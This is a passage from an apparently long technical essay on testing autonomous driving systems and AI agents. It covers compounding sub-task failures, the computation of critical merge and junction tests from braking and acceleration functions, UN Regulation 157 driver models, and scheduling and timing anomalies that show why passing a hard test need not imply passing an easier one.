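Compounding of small error rates can't explain the drop for the prompted agents. At 94% success per part, compounding alone would give 88% success on two-part tasks and 61% even on eight-part tasks. For the fine-tuned agents, 85.4% per part would give 73% on two-part tasks and 62% on three-part tasks, so compounding could account for much more of their drop. The comparison is rough because the single-task averages include harder tasks than most of those Furuta and colleagues combined.

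For each task, they also multiplied the success rates of the parts and compared the product with the measured success rate. The correlation was 0.69, so the product explains about half of the variation between tasks. Longer instructions and more deeply nested pages were associated with lower success rates.

The last column isolates the effect of wording. The agent must do the same tasks in the same order, but the instruction now reads "do B, after doing A". Success fell again, most sharply for the fine-tuned agents. A tester who checks B only under its original instruction has therefore not tested it from the state in which the agent will start it.

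Better models narrowed the gap but did not close it. The best prompting method reached 56.0% on the joined tasks with GPT-4. The best fine-tuned model, HTML-T5++, scored 95.2% on single tasks and 61.5% on joined ones.

### Newer measurements

Those models are now several generations old, but the gap has reappeared on longer tasks. In *AgentSynth* (2025), a set of computer-use tasks at six levels of difficulty, OpenAI's o4-mini completed 18% of tasks at level 1 and 4% at levels 5 and 6. Humans completed 70% of the hardest ones. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) uses command-line tasks that take about an hour and a half per run, and awards partial credit for sub-tasks. In July 2026 the best of 17 models, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of the tasks, and the average was 6.4%, although many failed runs made real progress. Neither result shows how the same agents would do on each part alone, so low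 reliability on the parts may explain some of the shortfall.

*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. Given eight attempts at each task, a model trained only on short planning tasks solved 93.12% of short tasks at least once, 0.83% of medium-length ones, and 0% of long ones. The short tasks contain pieces of the long ones, so the model had practised the parts but never the longer sequences of states that long tasks involve.

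Some failures occur because success is defined too loosely for the earlier sub-task. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) ran five language models on 1,050 business tasks composed from reusable procedures. Some agents' scripts ran without an error but produced output that failed a later business check. If the exit condition is only that the script ran, the first sub-task passes and the next starts from bad data. The exit condition for such a sub-task has to cover everything that later steps will use.

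To separate failures caused by bad hand-overs from the ordinary compounding of failures across sub-tasks, a tester needs to know how often each sub-task succeeds when the agent reaches it. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) introduces a robot benchmark that measures each skill in isolation, then the share of attempted sub-tasks that succeed within a longer sequence, leaving out those the robot never reached. If the two rates match for the same mix of skills, the hand-overs cause no extra failures, and multiplying the isolated success rates should predict the success rate of the full task. A lower rate within the sequence means that the robot is arriving in states the isolated tests missed.

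A large gap can be avoided. *HeLM* (2026) describes a robot system that keeps a written record of its progress, and tests it on sequences of button presses. The system always pressed a button the requested number of times, up to seven. When it had to press buttons in a given order, it succeeded in at least 77% of runs with seven presses, which is about the rate expected if each press succeeded 96% of the time. A version that remembered selected camera images instead of keeping a written record scored 65.7% on new combinations of familiar sub-tasks, and in three of the task variants it failed to recognise when it had finished.

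## Computing the hardest test that can still be passed

Splitting a drive into merges, lane changes and crossings still leaves far too many versions of each to run. To run only the hardest version of each that can still be passed, a tester has to define "harder" and then calculate how hard a test can get before it becomes impossible to pass.

### Two definitions of "harder"

In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, which appeared in July 2025, Li and colleagues compare tests by what the ego vehicle can safely do in them. A response here is the sequence of positions and speeds that the ego vehicle goes through. Take two test cases, H and E, with the same road layout and the same starting state for the ego vehicle. H is at least as hard as E if

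safe responses to H ⊆ safe responses to E.

Every action that is safe in H is then also safe in E, and E may allow more. Suppose a car is approaching a merge from 150 m away in H and from 200 m away in E. If the ego vehicle can merge ahead of it in H by accelerating hard, the same acceleration works in E, where gentler acceleration might work too.

This order leaves many pairs of tests unranked. If the arriving car is nearer in one test and the front car is nearer in the other, each test can allow a response that the other rules out. Tests with different starting speeds for the ego vehicle aren't comparable, so every starting state has its own hardest test.

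Six months earlier, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, by Li and colleagues, used a looser definition: one test is more critical than another if the first having a safe response implies that the second has one. Read literally, this definition ranks almost nothing. If both tests are passable, the implication holds in both directions, so each is more critical than the other. A merge ahead of a fast car therefore ties with a merge onto an empty road, and every passable test counts as a hardest passable test.

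One repair is to apply the definition to all vehicles at once. One merge is then harder than another if every vehicle that can pass the first can also pass the second. If a slow lorry can merge ahead of a car 300 m away but not ahead of one 150 m away, the two tests differ in difficulty.

Even with this repair, the looser definition supports a weaker inference. Inclusion implies that a car is safe in E if it repeats exactly what it did in H, whereas existence implies only that E has some safe response, which the car may not produce.

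### Three functions that describe the car

Which responses are available depends on how quickly the car can brake and accelerate. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe this with three functions:

- B(v) is the braking distance from speed v, as in Bozga and Sifakis' proof.
- AT(v, x) is the time it needs to cover distance x while accelerating from speed v.
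- AV(v, x) is the speed it has reached by the end of that distance.

Three of the modular autopilots (Apollo, Autoware and LGSVL) define their acceleration and braking rates in code, so a tester can obtain the functions by integration. Apollo limits its deceleration to 6 m/s² and also limits how fast the deceleration may change. Braking from 80 km/h, or 22.2 m/s, then has three phases:

- The deceleration builds up to 6 m/s² over 1.5 seconds. The car covers 31.1 m and slows to 17.7 m/s.
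- The deceleration stays at 6 m/s² for about 1.45 seconds. The car covers 19.4 m and slows to 9 m/s.
- The deceleration fades to zero over 3 seconds, and the car covers its last 9 m.

So B(22.2) is 59.5 m. Full braking at 6 m/s² throughout would take only 41 m, which means B already includes the distance added by the autopilot's smoother braking.

Carla's built-in autopilot and the four end-to-end autopilots have no such definitions, so Li and colleagues measured the functions. For B(v), they put an obstacle in front of a car travelling at speed v and moved it further away on each run until the car stopped in time. For the end-to-end autopilots, they measured AT and AV by letting the car accelerate on a clear road and recording its time and speed at each distance.

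InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive share one set of values because their conventional controllers have the same settings. MILE has no such controller, so it has its own values. Li and colleagues found that MILE covers 6 m from a standstill in 1.6 seconds and reaches 6.5 m/s, an average acceleration of about 4 m/s², which is twice Apollo's limit. MILE also stops from 5 m/s within 2.4 m, compared with 6.1 m for Apollo.

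Measured this way, the functions mix what the car can do with how the network drives it. A network that brakes late and gently gets a larger B, so its "hardest" test must leave more room in front of the car and is therefore easier. The procedure for B also assumes that a car that stops for an obstacle 10 m away would stop for one 15 m away, which is a small case of the inference the method is supposed to justify. Finally, a network that accelerates briskly on an empty road may accelerate differently with another car in view.

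### The four critical distances

The ego vehicle can pass most of these tests by waiting. If it starts at speed vₑ and distance xₑ from the merge or junction, it can wait safely as long as B(vₑ) ≤ xₑ, however close the arriving car is. Li and colleagues therefore look for the hardest test in which going first is still safe. Except in lane changes, they usually start the ego vehicle at xₑ = B(vₑ), the last point from which it can still stop, so that it can either wait or go first.

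They then assume the worst that law-abiding traffic can do, which is that the arriving car approaches at the speed limit L and the front car stands still. This reduces the course of events to a few numbers. Let xₐ be the arriving car's distance from the merge or junction, f the distance from the far side of the merge or junction to the front car, and c the length of the ego vehicle's path through the junction.

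At a merge with a yield sign, the ego vehicle needs the time AT(vₑ, xₑ) to reach the merge point. The arriving car covers L·AT(vₑ, xₑ) in that time and must still have room to brake behind the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle in turn must be able to stop behind the front car. Going first is safe if

xₐ ≥ L·AT(vₑ, xₑ) + B(L) and f ≥ B(AV(vₑ, xₑ)).

In a lane change, the ego vehicle keeps its speed, so it takes xₑ/vₑ to reach the other lane, where xₑ is the distance it travels while changing over. The conditions become

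xₐ ≥ L·xₑ/vₑ + B(L) and f ≥ B(vₑ).

While the ego vehicle waits to change lanes, it must also be able to stop behind the car ahead in its own lane. Li and colleagues set xₑ to 13.5 m. With Apollo's braking and a speed limit of 80 km/h, an ego vehicle changing lanes at 10 m/s needs the arriving car to be about 90 m away. At 5 m/s it needs about 120 m, because the lane change takes twice as long.

At a crossing with a yield sign, the two cars part ways afterwards, so the arriving car needs no room to brake. Instead, the ego vehicle must have left the junction before the arriving car gets there:

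xₐ ≥ L·AT(vₑ, xₑ + c) and f ≥ B(AV(vₑ, xₑ + c)).

In the 2024 tests, c is 24 m. Apollo needs 6.0 seconds to clear the junction from a standstill 6 m before it, so the arriving car must be at least 133 m away. By the time it clears the junction, Apollo is travelling at 10.5 m/s and needs about another 19 m to stop.

At traffic lights, timing takes the place of the arriving car. In the worst case, the light turns yellow just as the ego vehicle decides to go. The vehicle must enter before the light turns red and leave before the cross traffic gets a green light. With 3 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds in which every light is red, going is safe if

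AT(vₑ, xₑ) ≤ 3 s, AT(vₑ, xₑ + c) ≤ 5 s and f ≥ B(AV(vₑ, xₑ + c)).

Apollo cannot cross the junction safely from some starting states. From a standstill at the line, it needs about 5.4 seconds to cover 24 m, so it has to stay there even if the road beyond is empty. If it is 17.3 m from the line and approaching at 10 m/s, it can clear the junction in about 3.3 seconds. The hardest passable test from that state has the front car about 32 m beyond the junction.

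### One merge in numbers

Suppose Apollo is stopped 10 m before a merge onto a road with a limit of 80 km/h. According to tables Li and colleagues calculated for Apollo, it reaches the merge after 3.7 seconds at 5.8 m/s. In that time, a car approaching on the road at the limit covers 22.2 m/s × 3.7 s ≈ 82 m. That car needs another 59.5 m to brake, assuming it brakes as Apollo does, so it must start at least 142 m away. Apollo needs about 8 m to stop from 5.8 m/s. The hardest merge Apollo can make ahead of the other car therefore has that car 142 m away and a stationary car 8 m past the merge point.

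In the July 2025 paper, Li and colleagues drop the term B(L) and require only that the ego vehicle reach the merge point before the arriving car, which gives a shorter distance of 82 m. At that distance, both cars would reach the merge point at the same moment, the ego vehicle at 5.8 m/s and the arriving car at 22.2 m/s. This condition makes more sense at a crossing, although even there the ego vehicle must also get out of the arriving car's way. At a merge, a tester who used it would mark a car as overcautious for waiting when the arriving car is 100 m away, even though waiting is the only safe choice.

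The figure of 142 m isn't exact either, because the ego vehicle keeps moving for a few metres after it merges, which gives the arriving car slightly more room. Li and colleagues (2024) also noted that going first can be safe at shorter distances if the arriving car slows down early. So they treat the calculated values as a guide. They start with a coarse grid of distances from 0 to 320 m in steps of 40 m, add distances around the critical values, and refine the grid where the ego vehicle switches from waiting to going.

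### Where the inclusion claim fails

Li and colleagues claim that a test gets easier if, at every time step, the arriving car is farther away and no faster, and the front car is farther away and no slower. They write that any response that was safe before the change is still safe after it. This lets them replace every course of events with the worst one, in which the arriving car is at the speed limit and the front car is at a standstill.

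The claim is true for an ego vehicle that goes first, because when it enters the merge, the arriving car has at least as much room to brake as in the harder test, and the front car is at least as far ahead. The claim is also true for an ego vehicle that stops before the merge and stays there.

It is false for one that goes second. Suppose Apollo again stands 10 m before the merge, the road beyond is clear, and it responds by waiting exactly five seconds and then going. It reaches the merge 8.7 seconds after the start. If the arriving car starts 20 m away at 22.2 m/s, it passes the merge point within a second, so the response is safe. If the car starts 193 m away at the same speed, it also reaches the merge point after 8.7 seconds, so moving it farther away makes the same response end in a crash.

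By the definition of inclusion, the test with the car at 193 m is therefore not easier than the one at 20 m. The order works as intended only when it is limited to responses in which the ego vehicle goes first. Li and colleagues' main inference still holds under this restriction, because they draw it from runs in which the ego vehicle merged or crossed ahead of the arriving car. But an oracle that records only "pass" isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the ego vehicle went first or waited.

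A sensible driver would pass both tests by waiting until the road is clear. It would wait for about a second in the first test, but in the second it could go at once and still merge first. These are different responses, so inclusion can't explain why the driver passes both. The driver passes both because of how it chooses its response, which the order doesn't describe.

### Unfair failures and lucky passes

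A false rejection occurs when a system fails a test that it could not have handled. Li and colleagues argue that most methods for generating critical tests risk false rejections because they make the other vehicles increasingly aggressive without checking that a safe response remains.

AV-Fuzzer, for example, searches for movements of other vehicles that lead to a crash. In *DiaVio*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024) ran it against Apollo for 24 hours and recorded 192 crashes. Two of the researchers separately judged which vehicle was at fault in each crash, and a third helped settle their disagreements. They attributed 41 crashes to Apollo and 151 (79%) to the other vehicles. In an earlier experiment that Lu and colleagues cite, 240 hours of automatic testing produced 1,109 crashes, all of them the fault of other vehicles.

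Some methods do better. Li and colleagues could not attribute 25 of 104 accidents in the Carla Leaderboard to the ego vehicle.

Sorting the crashes by hand, along with 19 from another tool, took Lu and colleagues three days. A language model they trained on American accident reports did the same job in two hours. But it classified 54 of the 192 crashes as Apollo's fault instead of 41, so a tester who relied on it would overstate Apollo's failures by about a third.

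A crash caused by another driver may also have been avoidable. If another car runs a red light, its driver is at fault, but an alert driver in the ego vehicle might still have braked in time. The 151 crashes are therefore poor evidence against Apollo, but they don't show that all 151 tests were impassable. To find out how many were, someone would have to calculate for each crash whether Apollo had a safe response. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only situations in which the ego vehicle has to give way and the other vehicles follow the rules.

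The opposite error is false acceptance, in which a careless driver who never changes speed passes the test by luck. The three functions show that the range between tests that are too hard and tests that are too easy can be narrow.

When Apollo is 20 m from a merge and moving at 5 m/s, it reaches the merge in 2.9 seconds if it accelerates and 4.0 seconds if it doesn't. The arriving car covers 24 m in the 1.1 seconds between those times, so Apollo has to accelerate to go first safely only if that car starts within a particular 24 m band. If Apollo is moving at 10 m/s instead, the two times are 1.8 and 2.0 seconds, and the band is about 4 m wide, so a grid with 40 m steps would usually miss it.

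### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulators also need to decide which crashes count against a system. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers automated lane keeping systems, which take over the driving on motorways. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation requires the system to avoid accidents in preventable situations, but only to make them less severe in unpreventable ones.

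The regulation bases this line on the performance of a "competent and careful" human driver, whereas Li and colleagues base it on the car's own braking and acceleration. As guidance, the regulation includes two computer models of such a driver. The models cover cars that cut in, cars that leave the lane and reveal a slower vehicle ahead, and cars ahead that brake. Both models can only brake, not steer.

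*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how two human benchmark models handle a cut-in. The first begins to react when the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to get ready to brake, during which a car at 22.2 m/s travels about 26 m. It then brakes at up to 7.6 m/s², but only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The second, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 m/s² for a possible collision and 6 m/s² for an imminent one.

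Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from an American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each one, another car cut in sharply and the driver braked in time. They reconstructed each event, removed the driver's braking and let each model drive instead. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

| | First model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
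| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Compared with the human driver | later in 27 | earlier in 28 |
| Median difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

In the three crashes, the other car moved sideways quickly, and the first model's fixed delays were too long. This model is part of the guidance for approving vehicles. Used as a benchmark, it would classify three crashes that ordinary drivers avoided as unpreventable. An automated car that crashed in the same situations would then be excused, which is a false acceptance.

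The Fuzzy Safety Model may instead react too early. In one event it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues point out that it could avoid a crash because it had already slowed for a harmless wobble. The crash would then count as preventable, even if no careful human could have prevented it. The human drivers avoided all 38 crashes, so the sample can't show how often this happens. Their results do suggest that the first model is too slow for some cut-ins, even compared with volunteers who were mostly young and probably no more careful than average.

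The regulation also has a simpler threshold. In the original text, as Lexploria reproduces it, the duty to avoid a car that cuts in depends partly on whether its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed text for newer UN rules, would let manufacturers choose their own method, with none ranked above another in advance, but they would have to explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver.

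Another drawback of using a human benchmark for automated systems is that a crash no human could avoid isn't counted as a failure, even if the machine can react fast enough to avoid it. Li and colleagues add that evidence of an autopilot doing better than human drivers overall can hide cases where the autopilot fails and a human would succeed.

### Agents without a braking distance

Braking distance does not apply to a program that plays a grid game or to a language-model agent that books travel on a simulated website. For such agents, a tester needs another way to show that a safe response exists and to find how difficult a test can become before no safe response exists.

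Testers of driving systems already have some alternatives. Li and colleagues describe methods that use a trusted reference controller or a constraint solver to look for a safe response, and make the test harder until they can't find one. Other methods calculate how much of the road the ego vehicle can still reach without a collision. The driver models in Regulation 157 are reference controllers of a kind.

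A reference controller proves that a test is passable by passing it, but its failure doesn't prove that the test is impossible, because a better controller might still pass. The hardest passable tests can therefore be ones that the reference controller fails. Li and colleagues add that computing a safe response can be as complex as designing an autopilot.

In a small game with known rules, exhaustive search shows whether a test can be passed. If a door closes after 12 moves and the shortest route to it takes 13, the test is impassable. The length of the shortest route serves the same purpose as AT does for a car. Exhaustive search isn't feasible for the travel-booking agent. One recorded success, by a person or another agent, proves that a booking task is possible, so a failure on it is fair evidence against the agent under test. But repeated failures don't prove that a task is impossible,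 so the tester can't tell how much harder a passable task could get.

The tester would also need a reason to think that safe responses carry over from one task to another. For cars that go first, the reason is physical, since extra distance only adds room. A step limit gives a similar guarantee if the agent's surroundings don't otherwise change, because any sequence of actions that finishes the task within ten steps also finishes it under a limit of twenty. Few other changes to a web task offer this guarantee, since even an added line of text on the page can make a different action the right one.

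## Why passing a hard test need not imply passing an easier one

A car with Apollo's brakes and acceleration stands 10 m before a merge. The hardest merge it can make by going first has the arriving car 142 m away. Suppose its autopilot passes that test. A tester would like to conclude that it would also merge safely with the arriving car 160 m away. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Every safe way of going first at 142 m is also safe at 160 m.
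2. The autopilot went first safely at 142 m.
3. Therefore, there is a safe way of going first at 160 m.
4. Therefore, the autopilot will respond safely at 160 m.

The previous section established the first step, and a test run established the second. The third follows from them, because the autopilot could repeat what it did at 142 m. The fourth doesn't follow, because the first three steps establish what the situation allows, not how the autopilot chooses its response. The distance to the arriving car is part of the autopilot's input, so it may respond differently when that distance changes.

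Li and colleagues write that when safe responses exist, an autopilot can still choose an unsafe one, or it can choose a safe one that is needlessly slow or a safe one that makes good progress.

### A merge that fails at the easier distance

Suppose the autopilot is a learned policy. At 142 m it accelerates fully, reaches the merge point in 3.7 seconds and leaves the arriving car just enough room to brake, so it passes the test.

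When the arriving car starts 160 m away, the policy eases off and takes 5.0 seconds to merge. The arriving car, travelling at 22.2 m/s, covers 111 m in that time. It has 49 m left but needs 59.5 m to brake, so the policy fails the easier test. A merge this slow needs the car to start about 171 m away. The policy can't make room by driving on, because in both tests a stationary car blocks the road 8 m past the merge point. If the policy had accelerated as it did at 142 m, the arriving car would have had 78 m to brake.

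Easing off for a larger gap is ordinary driving, and the policy's mistake is only that it eases off too much. Let T(x) be the time it takes to reach the merge point when the arriving car starts x metres away. With the speed limit L and the braking distance B(L), the earlier condition for going first safely becomes

T(x) ≤ (x − B(L)) / L.

This allows 3.7 seconds at 142 m, 4.5 seconds at 160 m and 5.0 seconds at 171 m, or about 0.045 seconds more for each extra metre. Going from 142 m to 160 m gave the policy 0.8 more seconds, but the policy took 1.3 seconds longer.

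The same gentle merge is safe again from 171 m onwards. The policy therefore passes at 142 m, fails between the distance where it starts to ease off and 171 m, and passes from there on. A tester who checked only the hardest case and an easier one at 200 m would see two passes.

### The missing premise

Concluding that a system that passes one test would pass every easier test requires assuming that the system is rational. In 2024, Li and colleagues calculated their critical tests under rationality assumptions that, they wrote, "any well-designed autopilot must satisfy", and by 2025 they were testing whether autopilots satisfy them.

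They relate the property to a principle from Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. Under this principle, a system that knows an action will lead to its goal will take that action. Newell (1981), in *The Knowledge Level*, proposed describing a system by its goals and knowledge. An observer can then use the principle to predict what the system will do without examining how it works inside.

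Newell's principle is weaker than what the tester needs, because it covers only actions that the system knows will work. An autopilot could follow it and still fail at 160 m if it wrongly judged the gentle merge to be safe. The tester also has to assume that an autopilot able to identify a safe response in the harder test can identify one in the easier test. Li and colleagues make this assumption by interpreting the principle to mean that the autopilot always chooses the most appropriate possible response.

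An autopilot can be rational in this sense and still drive badly. One that crashes in every test is rational, because it never passes a hard test while failing an easier one. Rationality only lets testers infer from a pass on a hard test that the autopilot would also pass easier ones.

### Systems that satisfy it

A system can be rational by ignoring the difference between two tests. A car that always accelerates fully when it merges behaves the same way at 160 m as at 142 m, so the first step of the argument guarantees that it is safe. Even the careless driver who never changes speed is rational in this way. If they clear the merge ahead of a car 60 m away, they also clear it ahead of a car 80 m away travelling at the same speed.

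A planner that always finds a safe plan when one exists will also pass both tests, but rationality doesn't require that much. For example, a planner might have a fixed menu of 50 acceleration profiles, correctly check each one for safety, and pick any that passes. If a profile is safe at 142 m, it is still on the menu and safe at 160 m, so the planner has a safe profile to pick there even if its menu leaves out most of the safe ways to merge. This guarantee no longer holds if the menu depends on the situation, the safety check is inaccurate, or the planner runs out of time before it reaches a safe profile.

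A simple rule with a correct threshold is also safe at every distance. The car accelerates fully if the arriving car is at least 142 m away and otherwise waits. A threshold of 150 m is safe too, though the car then waits unnecessarily at 145 m.

Suppose the tested car goes only when the arriving car is more than 130 m away, and this threshold is too low. When the arriving car is 120 m away, the tested car waits and passes the test. At 135 m, which should be easier, it goes and leaves the arriving car too little room to brake. It passed at 120 m by waiting, so that result is no evidence about whether it goes safely.

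### Why training does not guarantee rationality

A network that learns to drive by imitation starts from recorded situations xᵢ and what a human driver did in each, yᵢ. Training adjusts the network f to reduce its average error over the N examples,

(1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far the network's output is from the driver's. Each term in the sum concerns one example. No term compares two situations, so training doesn't penalise a network for handling 160 m worse than 142 m. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to collect more reward, normally has the same gap, since it raises the average reward over many attempts.

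The network's error in a given situation depends partly on how many similar examples it trained on, and the easy situations may not have the most examples. If engineers add many near-critical merges to the training data, the network may be more accurate at 142 m than at 160 m.

One can still reasonably argue that networks should usually do better on easier tests, because those tests allow larger errors. Suppose a network has learned to accelerate fully at every distance but does so imperfectly. At 142 m it has almost no time to spare. At 160 m it can arrive 0.8 seconds late and still be safe, and at 200 m, 2.6 seconds late. A network whose delay never exceeded 0.8 seconds would therefore pass every test from 160 m upwards.

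This argument depends on the network learning the same response for every distance. Human drivers merge more gently when the arriving car is farther away, so a network that copies them uses up the spare time. Suppose the recorded drivers accelerate hard if the arriving car is closer than 175 m and gently if it is farther away. The network learns the same pattern but switches at 155 m. If few training examples fall between 155 and 175 m, the mistake barely affects the average error. But the network now fails from 155 m to almost 171 m.

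Engineers can prevent some of these failures by building a constraint into the network. For example, a monotone network's output can move in only one direction as a chosen input increases. Ordinary training imposes no such constraint.

### Shorter tasks that finish later

According to Li and colleagues, engineers often make the same inference when they test hardware and real-time systems (computer systems that must finish their work by set deadlines). They check the worst case and assume the system will handle the easier ones. But the inference can fail there too, even when every rule the system follows is known.

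*Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (Graham, 1966) studies several identical processors working through a list of tasks. Some tasks can start only after certain others have finished. Whenever a processor is free, it takes the first task on the list that is ready. Graham showed that the whole job can take longer if the tasks get shorter, if fewer of them have to wait for others, or if there are more processors. He credited a 1960 report by P. Richards with pointing this out first.

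Harvey Mudd College's *Scheduling Anomalies* illustrates the effect with nine tasks on three processors. Task 1 takes 3 units of time, tasks 2 to 4 take 2 each, tasks 5 to 8 take 4 each, and task 9 takes 9. Task 9 must wait for task 1, and tasks 5 to 8 must wait for task 4. The list is in numerical order. The table compares the resulting schedule with the one the same rule produces when every task is one unit shorter.

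| | Original tasks | Every task one unit shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Processor 1 | task 1 (0–3), task 9 (3–12) | task 1 (0–2), task 5 (2–5), task 8 (5–8) |
| Processor 2 | task 2 (0–2), task 4 (2–4), task 5 (4–8), task 7 (8–12) | task 2 (0–1), task 4 (1–2), task 6 (2–5), task 9 (5–13) |
| Processor 3 | task 3 (0–2), idle (2–4), task 6 (4–8), task 8 (8–12) | task 3 (0–1), idle (1–2), task 7 (2–5) |
| Everything finished at | 12 | 13 |

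In the original schedule, task 1 finishes while task 4 is still running. Task 9, the longest, is then the only task ready, so it starts early. When the tasks are shorter, tasks 1 and 4 finish at the same time. Tasks 5, 6 and 7 come before task 9 on the list, so they take all three processors and task 9 has to wait until time 5.

With a deadline of 12, this system passes the harder test and fails the easier one. Starting every shortened task at its original time would finish the job at 11 and pass the easier test, but the scheduling rule doesn't produce that schedule. The other two changes delay the job even more. Harvey Mudd College gives a finishing time of 15 with a fourth processor, and 16 if tasks 5 to 8 no longer have to wait for task 4.

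Graham could at least limit the damage. If the number of processors goes from n to n′, and the tasks get no longer and gain no new prerequisites, then

new finishing time ≤ (1 + (n − 1)/n′) × old finishing time.

If the number of processors stays at three, the job can take at most 5/3 as long as before, even if the order of the list also changes. Graham derived this limit from the scheduling rule, which ensures that whenever a processor is idle, another is working on a task in a chain that must run in sequence. A tester has no comparable rule for a trained network, and so cannot derive a limit on how much worse the network might do on an easier test.

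### When a faster step slows a processor down

The same thing happens inside a single processor. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory. If the data it needs is there (a hit), it continues quickly, and if not (a miss), it has to wait for slower memory. *Timing anomalies in dynamically scheduled microprocessors* (Lundqvist and Stenström, 1999) showed that a miss can sometimes make the whole program finish sooner than a hit.

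*A Definition and Classification of Timing Anomalies*, by Reineke, Wachter and colleagues, explains one way this can occur. If instruction A finishes early, instruction B can start early and occupy a unit that the more important instruction C needs, which delays C and everything that depends on it. If A has to wait for memory, C gets the unit first. The paper traces this kind of anomaly to the same cause as Graham's, a greedy scheduler that starts whatever is ready.

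Engineers who need to know a program's longest possible running time therefore can't assume a miss wherever they are unsure. They have to follow both possibilities, and the number of combinations soon becomes too large to check.

Simple processors can have this problem too. Reineke and colleagues describe the Motorola ColdFire 5307, which executes instructions in order but has an unusual rule for replacing data in its cache. Under that rule, a hit can leave the cache in a worse state for later instructions than a miss would. An agent with memory could have a similar problem if an easy start left it less prepared for what came next.

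*Revisiting Timing Anomalies in Predictable In-Order Pipelines* (Rouizi, Asavoae and colleagues, 2025) examines SIC, a processor designed to prevent such anomalies. SIC doesn't predict which way a program will branch, and it handles memory requests strictly in program order. As a result, an execution that is behind another can't overtake it in the next clock cycle. Rouizi and colleagues proved that in SIC a locally faster step never makes the whole program slower. But a small delay can still grow into a larger one, and designs of this kind are usually somewhat slower on average.

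### Deadlines that survive an improvement

For real-time systems, *Sustainable Scheduling Analysis* (Baruah and Burns, 2006) calls the desired property sustainability. Engineers use a schedulability test, usually a calculation, to decide in advance whether a set of tasks will meet all its deadlines. The test is sustainable if every system that passes still meets its deadlines when tasks run for less time, arrive later, become ready to run sooner after arriving, or have later deadlines.

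Not every schedulability test is sustainable. One well-known exact test simulates the schedule over a long enough period, and a set of tasks passes if none misses a deadline. Baruah and Burns give an example with two tasks that each need one unit of time and must finish within one unit of arriving. The first arrives at times 0, 2, 4, … and the second at 1, 3, 5, …. The tasks never overlap, so they pass the test.

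If the second task instead arrives only every three units, at 1, 4, 7 and so on, there is less work to do, but both tasks arrive at time 4 and one of them has to miss its deadline. Unlike in Graham's example, no schedule could meet both deadlines. The argument fails at its first step here because the apparent improvement removed the only safe response. Moving the arriving car farther away can have the same effect if the ego vehicle waits before it goes.

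Baruah and Burns also show how to complete the argument for a scheduler that always runs the job with the earliest deadline, on one processor that can interrupt its jobs. If this scheduler meets every deadline for one set of jobs, the same schedule still works when the jobs become shorter or their deadlines later. Other researchers had already proved that this scheduler meets every deadline whenever any scheduler could, so it will also succeed on the easier jobs, possibly with a different schedule. This argument has the same form as the one about the merge, but uses a theorem about the scheduler instead of the assumption of rationality.

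Another standard method, response time analysis, is sustainable because it assumes the worst throughout. For a system with fixed priorities and independent tasks, it finds the smallest response time R for task i that satisfies

R ≥ Cᵢ + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ,

where C is a task's longest running time, T is the time between its arrivals, and the sum covers all tasks with higher priority. The brackets mean rounding up. Shorter running times or longer gaps between arrivals can only reduce the right-hand side, so the calculated response time never gets worse. In exchange, the method rejects some systems that would have worked. It rejects the two alternating tasks from the start, because it allows for both arriving at once and calculates a response time of 2 for the lower-priority task.

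Baruah and Burns argue that engineers should usually prefer a cautious test that is sustainable to an exact one that isn't. They mention a control system that engineers had tuned for a certain delay between input and output. An upgrade to a faster processor shortened the delay, and the system controlled its equipment less well. They admit that such cases are hard to document.

*Sustainability in Real-time Scheduling* (Burns and Baruah, 2008) extended the term "sustainability" from schedulability tests to scheduling policies. The extended meaning is closer to what a tester needs for a learned driver, because rationality is a property of the driver being tested.

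### When the same test can end differently

So far, each test has had a single outcome. Many learned agents vary between runs, for example because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. "Passes the test" then has to become a probability. For a harder test H and an easier test E, the condition is

P(fail E) ≤ P(fail H).

The probability of failure must not rise as the test gets easier. Li and colleagues come close to this condition when they write that validation of critical cases must imply validation of less critical ones "with a high degree of probability". But their wording could also mean that the autopilot passes most of the easier tests. An autopilot that always passes 99 easier tests and always fails the hundredth would fit that reading but violate the condition on the hundredth test.

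If the condition holds, 300 straight passes on the hardest test show, with 95% confidence, that the agent's failure rate is at most 1% on that test and on each easier one. If it doesn't hold, those passes set no limit on the failure rate for any other test.

An agent that ignores the difference between the tests satisfies the condition here too. It gives each response with the same probability in both, and every response that is safe in H is safe in E. If its behaviour changes, the possible increase in failures depends on how much it changes. Let δ be the largest difference between the two tests in the probability of any set of responses. Then

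P(fail E) ≤ P(fail H) + δ.

This limit holds because every response that is safe in H is also safe in E, and the total probability of those responses is at most δ lower in E. Suppose the merging policy always goes first and chooses at random between full acceleration and a gentle merge. It merges gently in 2% of runs at 142 m and in 30% of runs at 160 m. Here δ is 0.28, and the failure rate rises from 2% to 30%, which is exactly the limit.

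A violation is also harder to recognise when outcomes vary. Suppose an agent fails each test 10% of the time, so the condition holds. If a tester runs each test once, there is a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that the agent passes the hard test and fails the easy one. The tester has to repeat both tests to tell such accidents from real violations. If the agent failed 2 of 100 runs of the hard test and 12 of 100 runs of the easy one, chance would be a poor explanation. With equal failure rates, 14 failures would split at least this unevenly in the same direction less than 1% of the time.

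## What eight autopilots did on easier and harder tests

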